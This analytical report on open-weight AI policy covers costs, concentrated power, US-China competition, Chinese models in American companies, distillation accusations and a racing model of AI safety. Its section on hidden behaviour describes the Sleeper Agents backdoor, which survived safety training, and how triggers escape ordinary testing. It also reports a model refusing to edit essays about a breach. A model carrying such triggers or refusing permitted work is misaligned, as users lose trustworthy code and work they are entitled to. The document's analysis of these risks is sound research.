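Hugging Face's investigation is a good example of why organisations want to keep data on their own machines. The log contained working credentials for the company's systems, and sending them to an outside provider would have created another risk.

The savings are less certain. Krikorian cites Mozilla's own research, which found that open models do about a third of the world's AI work but collect only about 4% of the money. In Forlini's *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's Greg Brockman disputes that they are "magically cheap", because someone still has to pay for the hardware. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), a paper on the economics of finding software flaws, adds the costs of engineers, maintenance and checking. A cheap model that reports many false flaws can cost more in staff time than it saves.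 The paper describes open models as most useful for particular steps, such as making a first pass through private code or drafting a repair.

Customers who hold the weights may still be unable to leave a vendor. Krikorian warns that companies can also lock customers in through the harness, the software around a model that determines what it can remember and do. He compares such customers to farmers who own their tractors while the manufacturer controls the software inside.

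### Concentrated power

The argument about concentrated power doesn't depend on whether attackers or defenders benefit more from open weights. The developer of a closed model alone decides what it will do, and Kapoor and colleagues object to this because people increasingly rely on such models for information and communication. This control has already affected users in small ways. Schneier reports that Claude Fable 5 would not edit his essay about the breach, so he got a weaker model instead. The same thing happened when the programmer Simon Willison (2026) tried to have it proofread his own essay, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*.

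The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that export controls and restricted releases could concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies, while drawing money and attention away from repairing vulnerable computer systems. Brookings is concerned that dominance by a few closed providers would lead to regulatory capture and rules that keep out new competitors. Tse and colleagues favour strict limits on dangerous releases, but they count the spread of power beyond a few countries and laboratories among the main benefits of open weights.

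But open weights spread the use of AI much more than the ability to make it. Kapoor and colleagues put the computing cost of training the Llama 2 models at about $6 million, a small fraction of what a leading model costs now. They doubted that open models would do much to reduce concentration among the companies that supply chips and computing power. Everyone who relies on open weights therefore depends on a few rich developers continuing to publish them. If those developers stop, existing copies will still work but will fall further behind newer models each month.

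Running the largest models also takes expensive hardware. According to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), this limits most people who run models locally to smaller and less capable ones. So power spreads mainly to companies, universities and governments, including the authoritarian governments that Amodei worries about. The same paper describes the basic trade-off of publishing weights, which prevents abuse by gatekeepers but also lets anyone use the model for attacks.

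How much danger is worth accepting to spread power depends on how capable a model must be to free people from the leading providers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the benefits of open weights may outweigh the risks for models "not capable enough to be dangerous". If such models are good enough for a hospital or a small country to do without a closed provider, developers can spread much power without publishing the most dangerous weights. But if power comes mainly from having the best model, older open models will spread little of it, and people who fear concentrated power will have to accept more of the risk of releasing stronger ones.

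## The case that the United States should lead in open models

A hospital can keep its records private with an open model from any country, but many American supporters of open weights want the model to be American because they expect the country that supplies the world's favourite models to gain power. As Luong (2026) notes in *Two Loops*, a staff paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 treats open models as critical to American leadership in innovation. China's plan also calls for open models. CSET's *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (2026) describes the American plan as a shift away from closed models.

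### How free weights could become influence

Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* gives the fullest account of how a country is supposed to benefit:

1. A developer publishes its weights. Most governments, universities and startups can't afford to train a frontier model, so they build on a free one.
2. They adapt the model to their own languages and laws, and build tools and products around it.
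3. The model ends up inside public services and industries in many countries.
4. The country it came from earns money from the business around it and gains lasting influence over security and technical standards.

Price is one reason companies choose Chinese open models. In January 2026, according to Luong, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens (words or parts of words) and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, though both had the same score on a widely used index. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) explains that any company with servers can sell access to an open model, and that competition between these companies pushes the price towards the cost of computing. In *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*, Frank gives the example of a startup that responded to lower prices by replacing Anthropic's Claude Sonnet with a DeepSeek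 model in its AI assistant, Lindy.

Developers also commonly adapt open models. The most downloaded model on Hugging Face in late 2025 was a small video-captioning model that ByteDance had made from an Alibaba model.

There is much less evidence that any of this gives a country influence. DeepSeek's R1 helped popularise two techniques that are now standard in frontier models, but American developers use them without owing China anything. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* (2026) suggests more modest gains, such as goodwill and some extra business for Chinese cloud companies. A model that avoids topics Beijing censors could plausibly influence values, since products built on it may avoid them too, although developers who have the weights can try to train that out.

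### What the adoption figures measure

The most detailed figures come from *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracks about 1,500 open language models. For *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million scientific articles for models that researchers had used. Chinese models are well ahead on some measures and far behind on others.

| Measure | Result | What it misses |
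|---|---|---|
| Total downloads from Hugging Face, November 2023 to March 2026 (Lambert and Brand) | Chinese models 1.15 billion, American models 723 million | Automated systems download the same model repeatedly, while a company may download once and use its copy for years |
| New public adaptations, February 2026 (Lambert and Brand) | 70% built on Chinese models | Private adaptations, and how much people use the public ones |
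| Tokens from open models on OpenRouter, January 2026 (Lambert and Brand) | Chinese models 72.7% | Closed models, models on companies' own machines, and open models outside the monthly top ten |
| Scientific papers using a single model family, January to June 2026 (Dunivin) | 44% used an open-weight family, most often a Chinese one | Use outside research |
| Visits to language model websites, August 2025 (RAND, cited by Luong) | American models 93% | Phone apps, and models that companies build into their own products |

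Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025, mostly because of small models from one company, Alibaba. Its Qwen family accounts for 942 million of the 1.15 billion Chinese downloads, and about three quarters of all downloads in the study are of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Lambert and Brand reply that their other measures show the same trend. Just Security gives China a smaller share, 41% of Hugging Face downloads over a year, perhaps because it counts more kinds of model.

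The figures for American companies are the weakest. Luong cites a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who roughly estimated that 80% of American startups build on Chinese models. The firm's published claim is narrower, that 80% of developers who build with open-source tools use Chinese models. If 25 of every 100 startups build on open models, the narrower claim would mean that 20 use Chinese models, not 80. The House Homeland Security Committee questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, but found that much of the use across the economy is hard to track. People can rename a model and build it into another product without saying where it came from.

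Dunivin's results suggest that Chinese models are less dominant abroad than the totals imply. Among 2026 papers that used a single model family, the adjusted share using a Chinese open-weight model was 37.1% for authors at Chinese institutions and 9.2% for papers with no visible link to China. The latter group used other open-weight models twice as often, at 18.5%. Scientists aren't typical customers, but this is some of the best evidence on whether other countries are adopting Chinese models.

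### Whether users stay

A supplier has little power over users who can easily leave, and shares of open-model use on OpenRouter have changed quickly. Meta's Llama models handled 37.4% of open-model tokens there in January 2025 but had dropped out of the monthly top ten by August. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, released in December 2025, had 27.2% by January 2026.

People who adapt models seem to switch more slowly. Llama was still the basis for 11% of new public adaptations in February 2026, probably because someone who has trained a model further and built tools around it has more work to redo when switching.

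Because users can switch models easily, China's lead is less secure, but an American lead would be too. An American developer could win users back quickly. Six months after its release, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had about 20 times as many downloads as Lambert and Brand's benchmark, which is roughly the tenth most popular model of its size at the same age. But the developer would have to keep winning them with each new release.

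Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, accepts that dependence on Chinese models is shallow today, since a government ministry could redo its training on an American model within months. Sharma worries more about what China is building around the weights. DeepSeek designed one model's data format for the next generation of Chinese chips, and eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's latest model running on the day it came out. If a country's chips, cloud contracts and engineers all come to depend on Chinese models, switching will be far harder than replacing a file. Users also need the next release, which the supplier can withhold.

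If Sharma is right, publishing weights won't gain the United States lasting influence unless it also offers other countries computing power and financing on terms they can accept.

### How open release feeds Chinese industry

Luong argues that open release also strengthens China at home, through two feedback loops.

In one feedback loop among software developers, a Chinese company publishes a model, others improve it or adapt it to a special purpose, and the next company starts from the better version instead of paying to train its own. DeepSeek, for example, built one of its R1 models on Qwen and reported that it could outperform OpenAI's o1-mini. Popular releases also help young companies attract staff and money. MiniMax became known through its open models, and its share price doubled on its first day of trading in Hong Kong in January 2026.

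The other loop is in manufacturing. A manufacturer trains a small model to spot defects on its production line. Cameras on the line produce data that nobody could collect from the internet, and engineers use the data to train a better model. Small models don't need the most advanced chips, so American export controls do little to slow this loop. Luong thinks it could give China a lasting advantage in manufacturing and robotics even if American frontier models stay ahead.

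The factory loop is the more original half of the argument, but the evidence for it is thin. Luong describes a factory in Guangdong where data from 5G cameras helped AI improve quality inspection, which cut equipment repair rates by 20% and saved about $140,000 a year. The example shows that the system was useful, but not that its data improved later models. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, complained in 2025 that China's high-quality data were "fragmented and scattered".

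The same factory could use an American open model instead of a Chinese one, so American leadership in downloads would do little to stop the factory loop and might even help it.

### Competition and safety

Most advocates of American leadership argue mainly from competition, as Williams does at the think tank CSIS, but they emphasise different things.

- Brookings calls policies that hold back American open-weight developers the greatest potential threat to American leadership in AI. It expects people to choose the best models wherever they come from, and cites Linux and Android as open systems that support very profitable businesses.
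- R Street Institute's *Model Panic* emphasises reliability. The export controls on Anthropic's models showed foreign customers that Washington could switch off American AI. Developers in Nairobi or Jakarta have good reason to prefer weights that nobody can switch off.
- The Manhattan Institute puts some of the blame on American developers, whose open releases are too irregular for customers to plan around. It would offer them antitrust protection in return for releases on a schedule.
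- CSET recommends more support for American open models, more permissive licences and changes to export controls.

One part of the competition case, Frank's argument that open models are a free input for American startups, doesn't require the models to be American. Lindy, for example, turned to a Chinese model to save money. Cheap AI for startups is therefore a reason to keep Chinese models available, and supports building American ones only if the Chinese supply might stop or fall behind. The R Street Institute says it might stop, because Beijing appears to be considering limits on overseas access to China's most advanced models.

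Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues for US leadership on safety grounds. Hedlin concedes that open weights carry special risks but says Chinese models will spread anyway. The United States has about 75% of the world's computing capacity and a lead in safety research, so Hedlin considers it better placed to invent safeguards that are hard to remove. It could then share them with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

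Hedlin also expects a safety agreement between the United States and China to be easier to reach if both have frontier open models, because each would be accepting comparable limits. If only China had such models, an American proposal to restrict them could look like a pretext for crippling China's industry.

Hedlin proposes that the government promise tens of billions of dollars to developers who build open models that meet set standards for performance and safety, and pay only on delivery. Hedlin also proposes that federal agencies favour American open models when they need customised ones, and that closed developers consider selling American open-weight developers the right to distil their models.

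The two kinds of argument could lead to different decisions about the same model. Under Hedlin's scheme, a developer would earn nothing for a capable model that failed the safety standard, but someone who cared only about market share would still have a reason to publish it.

### The comparison with electric cars

Brookings opposes a ban on Chinese models and compares such a ban to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which are high enough to amount to a ban. It says the tariffs raised prices, reduced choice and slowed innovation in the United States, while Chinese cars came to dominate markets abroad even faster.

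The comparison between cars and models works well for foreign markets, since keeping a Chinese product out of the United States does not make the American one more attractive in Brazil. It also works for American buyers, since Lindy would probably pay more if it had to stop using DeepSeek.

Two differences between Chinese models and Chinese cars strengthen the case against banning the models. Americans can download Qwen without paying Alibaba, so a ban would cost Chinese developers less than the tariffs cost Chinese carmakers. A ban would also be harder to enforce than the tariffs, because a file is easier to smuggle than a car.

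Brookings is less convincing on innovation. It gives no evidence that the tariffs helped Chinese carmakers abroad, where low prices could explain their success. Protection can also encourage investment by guaranteeing customers. Hedlin notes that some American open-weight developers report trouble raising money. A home market without Chinese rivals might help them. China restricts access to Hugging Face and its developers have thrived, but they also had Llama to build on, which suggests that access to foreign weights helped them.

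### Helping rivals and criminals

The main objection is that American weights help America's rivals and anyone else who downloads them, and Llama is also the best example of this. DeepSeek built some of its smaller R1 models on Llama. Luong cites reports that Meta decided to keep its next flagship model closed partly because it feared Chinese developers were using its work to catch up. Meta has since planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, however.

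Frank replies that foreign open models will remain available whatever the United States does to its own developers. The R Street Institute adds that restricting one model doesn't stop people from getting similar abilities from others. After Anthropic limited access to Mythos, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle got results comparable to Mythos's by running several older open models on the same software. This is useful evidence, but looking for flaws where someone has already found them is easier than finding them first.

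The argument that American open models add little risk because attackers can already use Chinese ones gets weaker as American models pull ahead. Withholding a model that only matches the best Chinese open model denies attackers very little, but releasing a much better one gives them something they couldn't download before. Advocates of American leadership generally want American models to be the best. They could reduce the danger by aiming for models that are about as capable as China's but cheaper to run or more trusted, though such models might win fewer users.

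Frank argues that the hard parts of making biological weapons are laboratory skill, materials and equipment, and that Congress should strengthen biosecurity directly. Stronger biosecurity is sensible whatever happens to open weights, but the argument leaves open how much a better model would help an attacker who already has a laboratory.

Hedlin answers that American models would be safer than the ones they replace. This helps with ordinary users, who might otherwise run a Chinese model with weaker safeguards. It does much less about criminals, who can ignore the popular model and download the least protected one that is good enough for their purposes. Hedlin's plan would stop them only if Chinese developers also adopted the new safeguards and those safeguards withstood deliberate attempts to remove them.

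## The case for keeping Chinese models out of American systems

Lindy saved money by moving its assistant to a DeepSeek model, and other American companies have made similar choices. The House chairmen think these companies are taking on risks they don't see. Critics of Chinese models make six separate claims about the risks but often treat them as one. The claims are strongest when someone uses a Chinese developer's app, which sends every request to the developer. Several are much weaker when a company downloads the weights and runs the model itself.

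| Claim | Does it apply when an American company runs the weights on its own servers? |
|---|---|
| User data reaches China | Mostly no. The developer receives nothing unless the company's own software sends it. |
| The weights contain hidden behaviour | Yes. Any such behaviour comes with the file. |
| Political bias affects the answers | Yes, though further training may reduce it. |
| China can later exploit dependence on its models | Partly. The company keeps its copy but relies on the developer for the next version. |
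| Use supports the Chinese military | Only indirectly, since the company need not send the developer money or data. |
| Use rewards the copying of American models | Partly. The developer may earn nothing but still gains a reputation and users. |

### The House report of 20 November

The Republican committee chairmen John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino make the fullest case in their 50-page report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), their committees wrote to Airbnb and Anysphere in April and to DoorDash in July, and all three companies supplied documents and briefed staff. The House Homeland Security Committee says the report also draws on classified briefings, closed-door roundtables, and talks with frontier AI developers and cybersecurity executives. Some of these developers and executives sell products that compete with Chinese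 models, and outsiders can check only some of the case because part of the evidence is in a classified annex.

The committees make five findings:

1. American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of this use is hard to track.
2. Companies choose the models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the frontier, and no American open-weight model competes on both price and performance.
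3. Much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models, and American firms help by supplying training data.
4. Beijing deliberately uses open release to make other countries dependent, and Chinese developers have begun to charge for it.
5. The risks are growing as the models become more capable, and ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how they behave.

The company documents are good evidence for the first two findings. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on a Moonshot model, and the public learned this only when an independent developer recognised the underlying model. DoorDash had deployed 25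 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

The committees call the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive", so the companies' answers can't show how common such use is. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), which covers roughly the first 20 pages of the report, found no allegation there that any of the three broke the law. It also gives the ranking on which the second finding is based, where the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

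The committees base their third finding on a September advisory from three American security agencies. They also cite a Forbes report that American data-labelling firms earn about $500 million a year from Chinese AI developers, though they treat that figure as unconfirmed.

The fourth finding depends on intentions. The chairmen quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described a strategy combining "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". They add that leading Chinese developers make heavy losses, which state investment funds and subsidised computing help to cover. This is good evidence that parts of the Chinese state want other countries to depend on Chinese models, but weaker evidence about why companies publish their weights, since Luong found that popular releases also attract staff and investors.

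### Who runs the server

Americans first worried about DeepSeek mainly because of its data collection. HSToday's *DeepSeek Exposed as CCP Tool for Espionage and Export Control Evasion* says the House Select Committee reported in April 2025 that DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a company the US government has designated a Chinese military company. CyberScoop makes clear that the committee was describing DeepSeek's website and app. People who run the downloaded weights instead send their questions only to whoever operates their server.

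Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology policy, uses this difference to answer the security argument. In Semafor, Sacks argues that safety depends on who "owns and operates" the server, not on who made the model. The House committees largely accept this about data. They think a company that hosts the models on American servers is much less likely to send its users' data straight to China.

The weights cannot connect to anything by themselves. The model produces text, and other software acts on it. If that software lets the model browse the web or send email, a faulty model could leak customer records even from a server in the United States, so the company using it needs to limit the model's access, as it would with an American model. Some developers also publish code with their weights, but engineers can read that code as they would any other.

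Sacks's test works well for data. It also covers the risk that a careless American provider could expose the same records, which a ban on Chinese models would not. But it doesn't help with faults in the weights themselves.

### Hidden behaviour

A model can behave normally on almost every request but badly when a particular phrase or fact appears. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) built such a model in *Sleeper Agents*, an experiment at Anthropic. They trained it to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when the year was 2024. The usual safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Training the model on prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour sometimes made it better at recognising its real trigger, which hid the behaviour from testers.

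The experiment shows that a developer could plant a trigger that survives later training, but not that any Chinese developer has done so. For evidence on Chinese models, the House committees cite independent researchers who found that some wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive topics. This effect is subtler than a planted trigger and may be accidental.

In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 wrote vulnerable code more often when prompts included certain details that should have made no difference. On the same sorts of coding task, R1 produced vulnerable code in 19% of cases without the details and in 27.2% of cases when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike suggested that training the model to follow the Communist Party's line might have had side effects on its coding. It didn't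 conclude that DeepSeek had intended this.

Ordinary testing would probably miss the difference. A company that asked R1 for 1,000 typical programs would have no reason to mention Tibet, so it would measure only the 19% rate. To find the effect, testers have to change details that look irrelevant, such as the customer, the place or the date, and compare the results. A deliberate trigger would be even harder to find. If it were one phrase among a million plausible ones, a tester who tried 10,000 of them at random would have a 1% chance of finding it.

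The danger depends largely on what the company uses the model for. If Airbnb's model writes a bad summary of a support call, an employee can usually correct it. Cursor's users put the code its model writes into their own products, where a weakness can go unnoticed for years. Companies can reduce this risk by scanning the code for flaws and having someone review it, which they should do with American models too. Holding the weights also helps, because the company can keep testing one fixed copy, while the provider of a closed model can change it without notice.

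### Political bias

According to the Select Committee's 2025 report, DeepSeek also shapes its answers to fit Communist Party propaganda, as Chinese law requires. CAISI reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Party narratives as the American models it tested.

A developer can censor a model by putting a filter on its own service or by training bias into the model itself. People who download the weights avoid the filter but still get the trained bias, though they can train the model again to answer more honestly. This is easiest when the bias is an obvious refusal, for instance to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. If the model gives a fluent answer that leaves out one side of a dispute, users may never notice.

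Bias matters little in software that estimates food delivery times, but much more in a history tutor or a news summary. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, worries that widespread use could cumulatively spread the Party's ideology "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". This concern is a reason to keep Chinese models out of some schools and newsrooms, but it does little to justify excluding them from warehouses.

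### Dependence and the comparison with Huawei

The chairmen compare Chinese models to two earlier products. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that network equipment from Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks. Small, mostly rural carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and it worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it. DJI's cheap drones spread similarly among police departments, farmers and power grid operators, and the federal government moved against new foreign-made drone models only in December 2025. The chairmen conclude that in both cases the response came much too late despite early warning.

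The comparison best explains how buyers behave. A carrier or a software company saves money immediately, while any harm to national security comes later and falls mostly on others. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told Smalley that companies would "as always, ignore security and safety issues" to keep their initial costs down. If so, choices that are sensible for each company could still leave the country too dependent on one foreign supplier.

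The comparison is weaker when it comes to what the supplier can do after the sale. The owner of a mobile base station relies on the manufacturer for software updates and often for maintenance, and a hostile manufacturer could use that access to watch traffic or shut the station down. DJI's drones also depend on software that the company controls. Alibaba has no such access to the copy of Qwen on Airbnb's servers, so it can't read the messages, change the model or switch it off. It could affect the model from outside only if the weights already contained a backdoor and someone put its trigger in a message or web page that the model would read.

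The chairmen argue that a model is harder to deal with than a radio because people can copy it, rename it and build it into other products. They are right that this makes a model harder to trace, as Composer 2 shows, but less convincing that it makes one harder to remove. DoorDash told investigators that replacing one Chinese model inside a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most of its other uses almost immediately. Replacing a model doesn't require new hardware or work on radio masts, so the $5 billion programme is a poor guide to what removing Chinese models would cost.

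American companies depend more on the models Chinese developers have yet to publish than on those already available. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, expects that China's most powerful models will not remain free to download. By July, Chinese regulators had reportedly discussed limiting overseas access (Tan, 2026, *China wants the world to use its AI*). If Beijing cut off new releases, Airbnb could keep using its current model for months while it switched to another, provided a good one existed. An American alternative would therefore offer better protection than a ban, and the committees themselves call for a national effort to build such an alternative.

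### The Chinese military

The committees found two Chinese military projects that use model families American companies also use. A July tender for a People's Liberation Army cyber training facility required bidders to integrate DeepSeek. The other project called for models from four Chinese developers on a network with no internet connection.

The tenders show that the Chinese military finds the models useful, but not that American companies contribute to its use of them, since it could use DeepSeek even if no American ever downloaded it. American users might help a little by publishing improvements to the models or by adding to the developers' reputation. The second project also supports Sacks's argument, because the Chinese military apparently sees a server cut off from the internet as a sensible precaution.

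In testimony to the Select Committee, Mahmood (2026) makes the more serious charge that China illicitly acquires American AI capabilities and uses them for authoritarian ends. If this is true, the harm happens when a Chinese developer trains on an American model's output, and barring Airbnb from using Qwen afterwards would not undo it.

### The distillation dispute

American AI companies made detailed accusations of copying in early 2026. Helen Toner, the head of CSET, told senators in April that, according to Anthropic, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude (Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). Fox News reported that Anthropic traced the activity through internet addresses, technical details of the requests and patterns unlike those of ordinary customers. The White House took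 up the complaint in April, three months before Kratsios's accusation about Moonshot and Fable.

On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the government's most detailed account of these campaigns. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. They describe distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

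The methods they describe are very different from ordinary use. The companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams. They also sent requests through grey-market resellers, known as "transfer stations", that hid where the requests came from. They prompted models to write out their reasoning step by step, since this teaches a student model how to solve a problem as well as the answer. MiniMax redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

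Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and the two American models came out that August and September. Later versions of V3 might explain part of the discrepancy, but not the agencies' dates. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models. These problems don't disprove the general accusation, but they are a reason to be careful with the lists of individual models.

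The agencies say only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this is a weaker claim than saying the government directed them.

#### The replies

The Next Web reports that none of the six companies answered requests for comment on the advisory. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The best-known reply from inside one of the companies came in July, when Moonshot employee Randy Xian joked that since Fable had gone public on 1 July and Kimi K3 had launched on 15 July, Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days (Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

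The joke is a good answer to the claim that Moonshot made all of K3 from Fable, but the agencies claim only that Moonshot used significant Fable data in training. Moonshot could have done that, because Fable was available in June, before its forced withdrawal, and a developer can add another model's answers late in training.

#### How much ability distillation can transfer

Toner told senators that distillation produces training data, which lets a developer speed up or skip some stages of its own work. It cannot copy a model wholesale, and the developer still needs chips, engineers and a capable base model. Toner found strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, but thought it unlikely that distillation was the main reason they keep up.

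Both sides can find support in the agencies' figures. RLHF Book's *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods* puts OpenThoughts 3, a public dataset for teaching models to reason, at about 10 billion tokens. So "billions of tokens" could mean about as much text as one public dataset, and less than 1% of the trillions of words used to train a frontier model. But a small amount of the right data can matter a lot near the end of training, when developers teach the model to reason, write code and use tools, which are the abilities the Chinese companies are said to have targeted.

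To measure how much the companies gained, someone would have to train the same model twice, with and without the American models' answers, and compare the results, because the number of requests doesn't measure the gain. Only Moonshot could do this for K3.

Kratsios argues that models built on distillation have "fragile foundations", because American companies will get better at blocking it (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). Better blocking could slow the next Chinese model, but a model that Airbnb has already downloaded will work as well as before. Interconnected, a technology blog, expects that a complete block would temporarily set back China's independent laboratories more than its large technology companies. Blocking may also matter less over time. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, notes that the best open-weight models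 are now strong enough to serve as teachers, so a developer may not need Claude or GPT.

#### Lawful and unlawful distillation

Google makes its Gemini Flash models by distilling larger ones, and academics distil commercial models for research. The American company Thinking Machines lawfully used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to help train its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. A rule against all distillation would therefore restrict American companies as well as Chinese ones. This is a good practical reason for the Nvidia letter to separate lawful uses from unlawful ones.

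According to bayesiansapien's *The Distillation Panic* (2026), Nathan Lambert objects to the phrase "distillation attacks" because it confuses a standard technique with the use of false identities, violations of terms of service and tricks that make a model reveal its reasoning. He thinks this confusion is driving bills and investigations aimed at American companies that build on Chinese models.

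"Theft" is also a disputed word for what the Chinese companies did. The AI experts whom Shen quotes point out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. The three leading American developers treat the activity as a breach of contract because it violates their terms of service, though Toner notes that recreating a competitor's training data might also count as taking a trade secret. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* observes that artists, authors and news organisations are suing American developers for training on copyrighted work. Those lawsuits don't excuse the use of thousands of fake accounts, but they do make the developers' complaint look less principled.

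Stopping the abuse without hurting honest customers is hard. Kyle Chan of Brookings compares finding it among ordinary requests to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack" (O'Brien (2026), in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*). The agencies advise American companies to give suspected distillers subtly worse answers without telling them. Customers wrongly suspected of distilling then pay for bad answers and have no way to find out.

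Keeping Chinese models out of American companies would be an indirect way to punish distillation. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees they had paid nothing to any Chinese developer, so a ban would reduce those developers' publicity but not their revenue from either company. That could change as new Chinese licences require some large users to negotiate terms. For now, closing fake accounts and sharing information about resellers would do more to hurt the companies that copy models, without disrupting Airbnb's customer service.

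## The case for cooperation, and how China and importing countries see open weights

Amodei and the House chairmen disagree about what to do with Chinese weights, but both assume that the United States has to stay ahead of China. Some researchers think that assumption is dangerous. If two countries each believe that the first to build very powerful AI wins everything, each has a reason to skip precautions that slow it down, and a disaster that hurts both becomes more likely.

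*Against racing to AGI* (2025) collects examples of the view it opposes, that countries should race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. It notes that Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman both say a more democratic world depends on democracies building AGI first. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose forecasts have reportedly been influential in Washington, expects superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage. If they are right about what the winner would gain, a country might sensibly accept some extra risk to avoid losing, but this becomes a problem when its rival reasons the same way.

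### The racing model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far such reasoning could go. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c-s$, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$, regardless of the other teams' precautions.

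A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets $1-e$, where $e$ is its enmity towards the rival. At $e=0$ it doesn't care who wins, and at $e=1$ a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, $n$ teams settle on a safety level of

$$s=\frac{\mu}{en},$$

or on total safety if the formula gives more than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its own choice alone.

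If two teams with $e=1$ and $\mu=1$ both choose total safety, each has a 50% chance of building a working AI. If one team then lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of finishing first rises by about one percentage point, which raises its expected payoff by about 0.01. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI now has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so the other team lowers its safety too.

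Each team gains from further safety cuts until both reach a safety level of 0.5. A win is then worth only half as much, so the gain and loss from the next cut are both 0.005. At that point the chance of disaster is 50%, and competing has left both teams worse off, with each one's chance of building a working AI down from 50% to 25%.

Lower enmity helps, but how much depends on what the teams know. The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster for two teams with $\mu=1$:

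| What each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% |

Either kind of knowledge is worse than none, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks to keep up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. More competitors can also raise the risk. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, the chance of disaster is 80%.

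The model is older than the dispute over open weights, and its implications for them are mixed. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity. At an enmity of 1, cutting the lead from 0.6 to 0.2 also cuts the safety level from 0.6 to 0.2. Open releases that help followers catch up would therefore make the leader less careful. This supports Amodei's case for chip controls, since a wider American lead would give American companies more time for precautions, if they chose to use it. But Armstrong and colleagues also recommend sharing technologies and discoveries to reduce enmity, and publishing weights is one way to do that.

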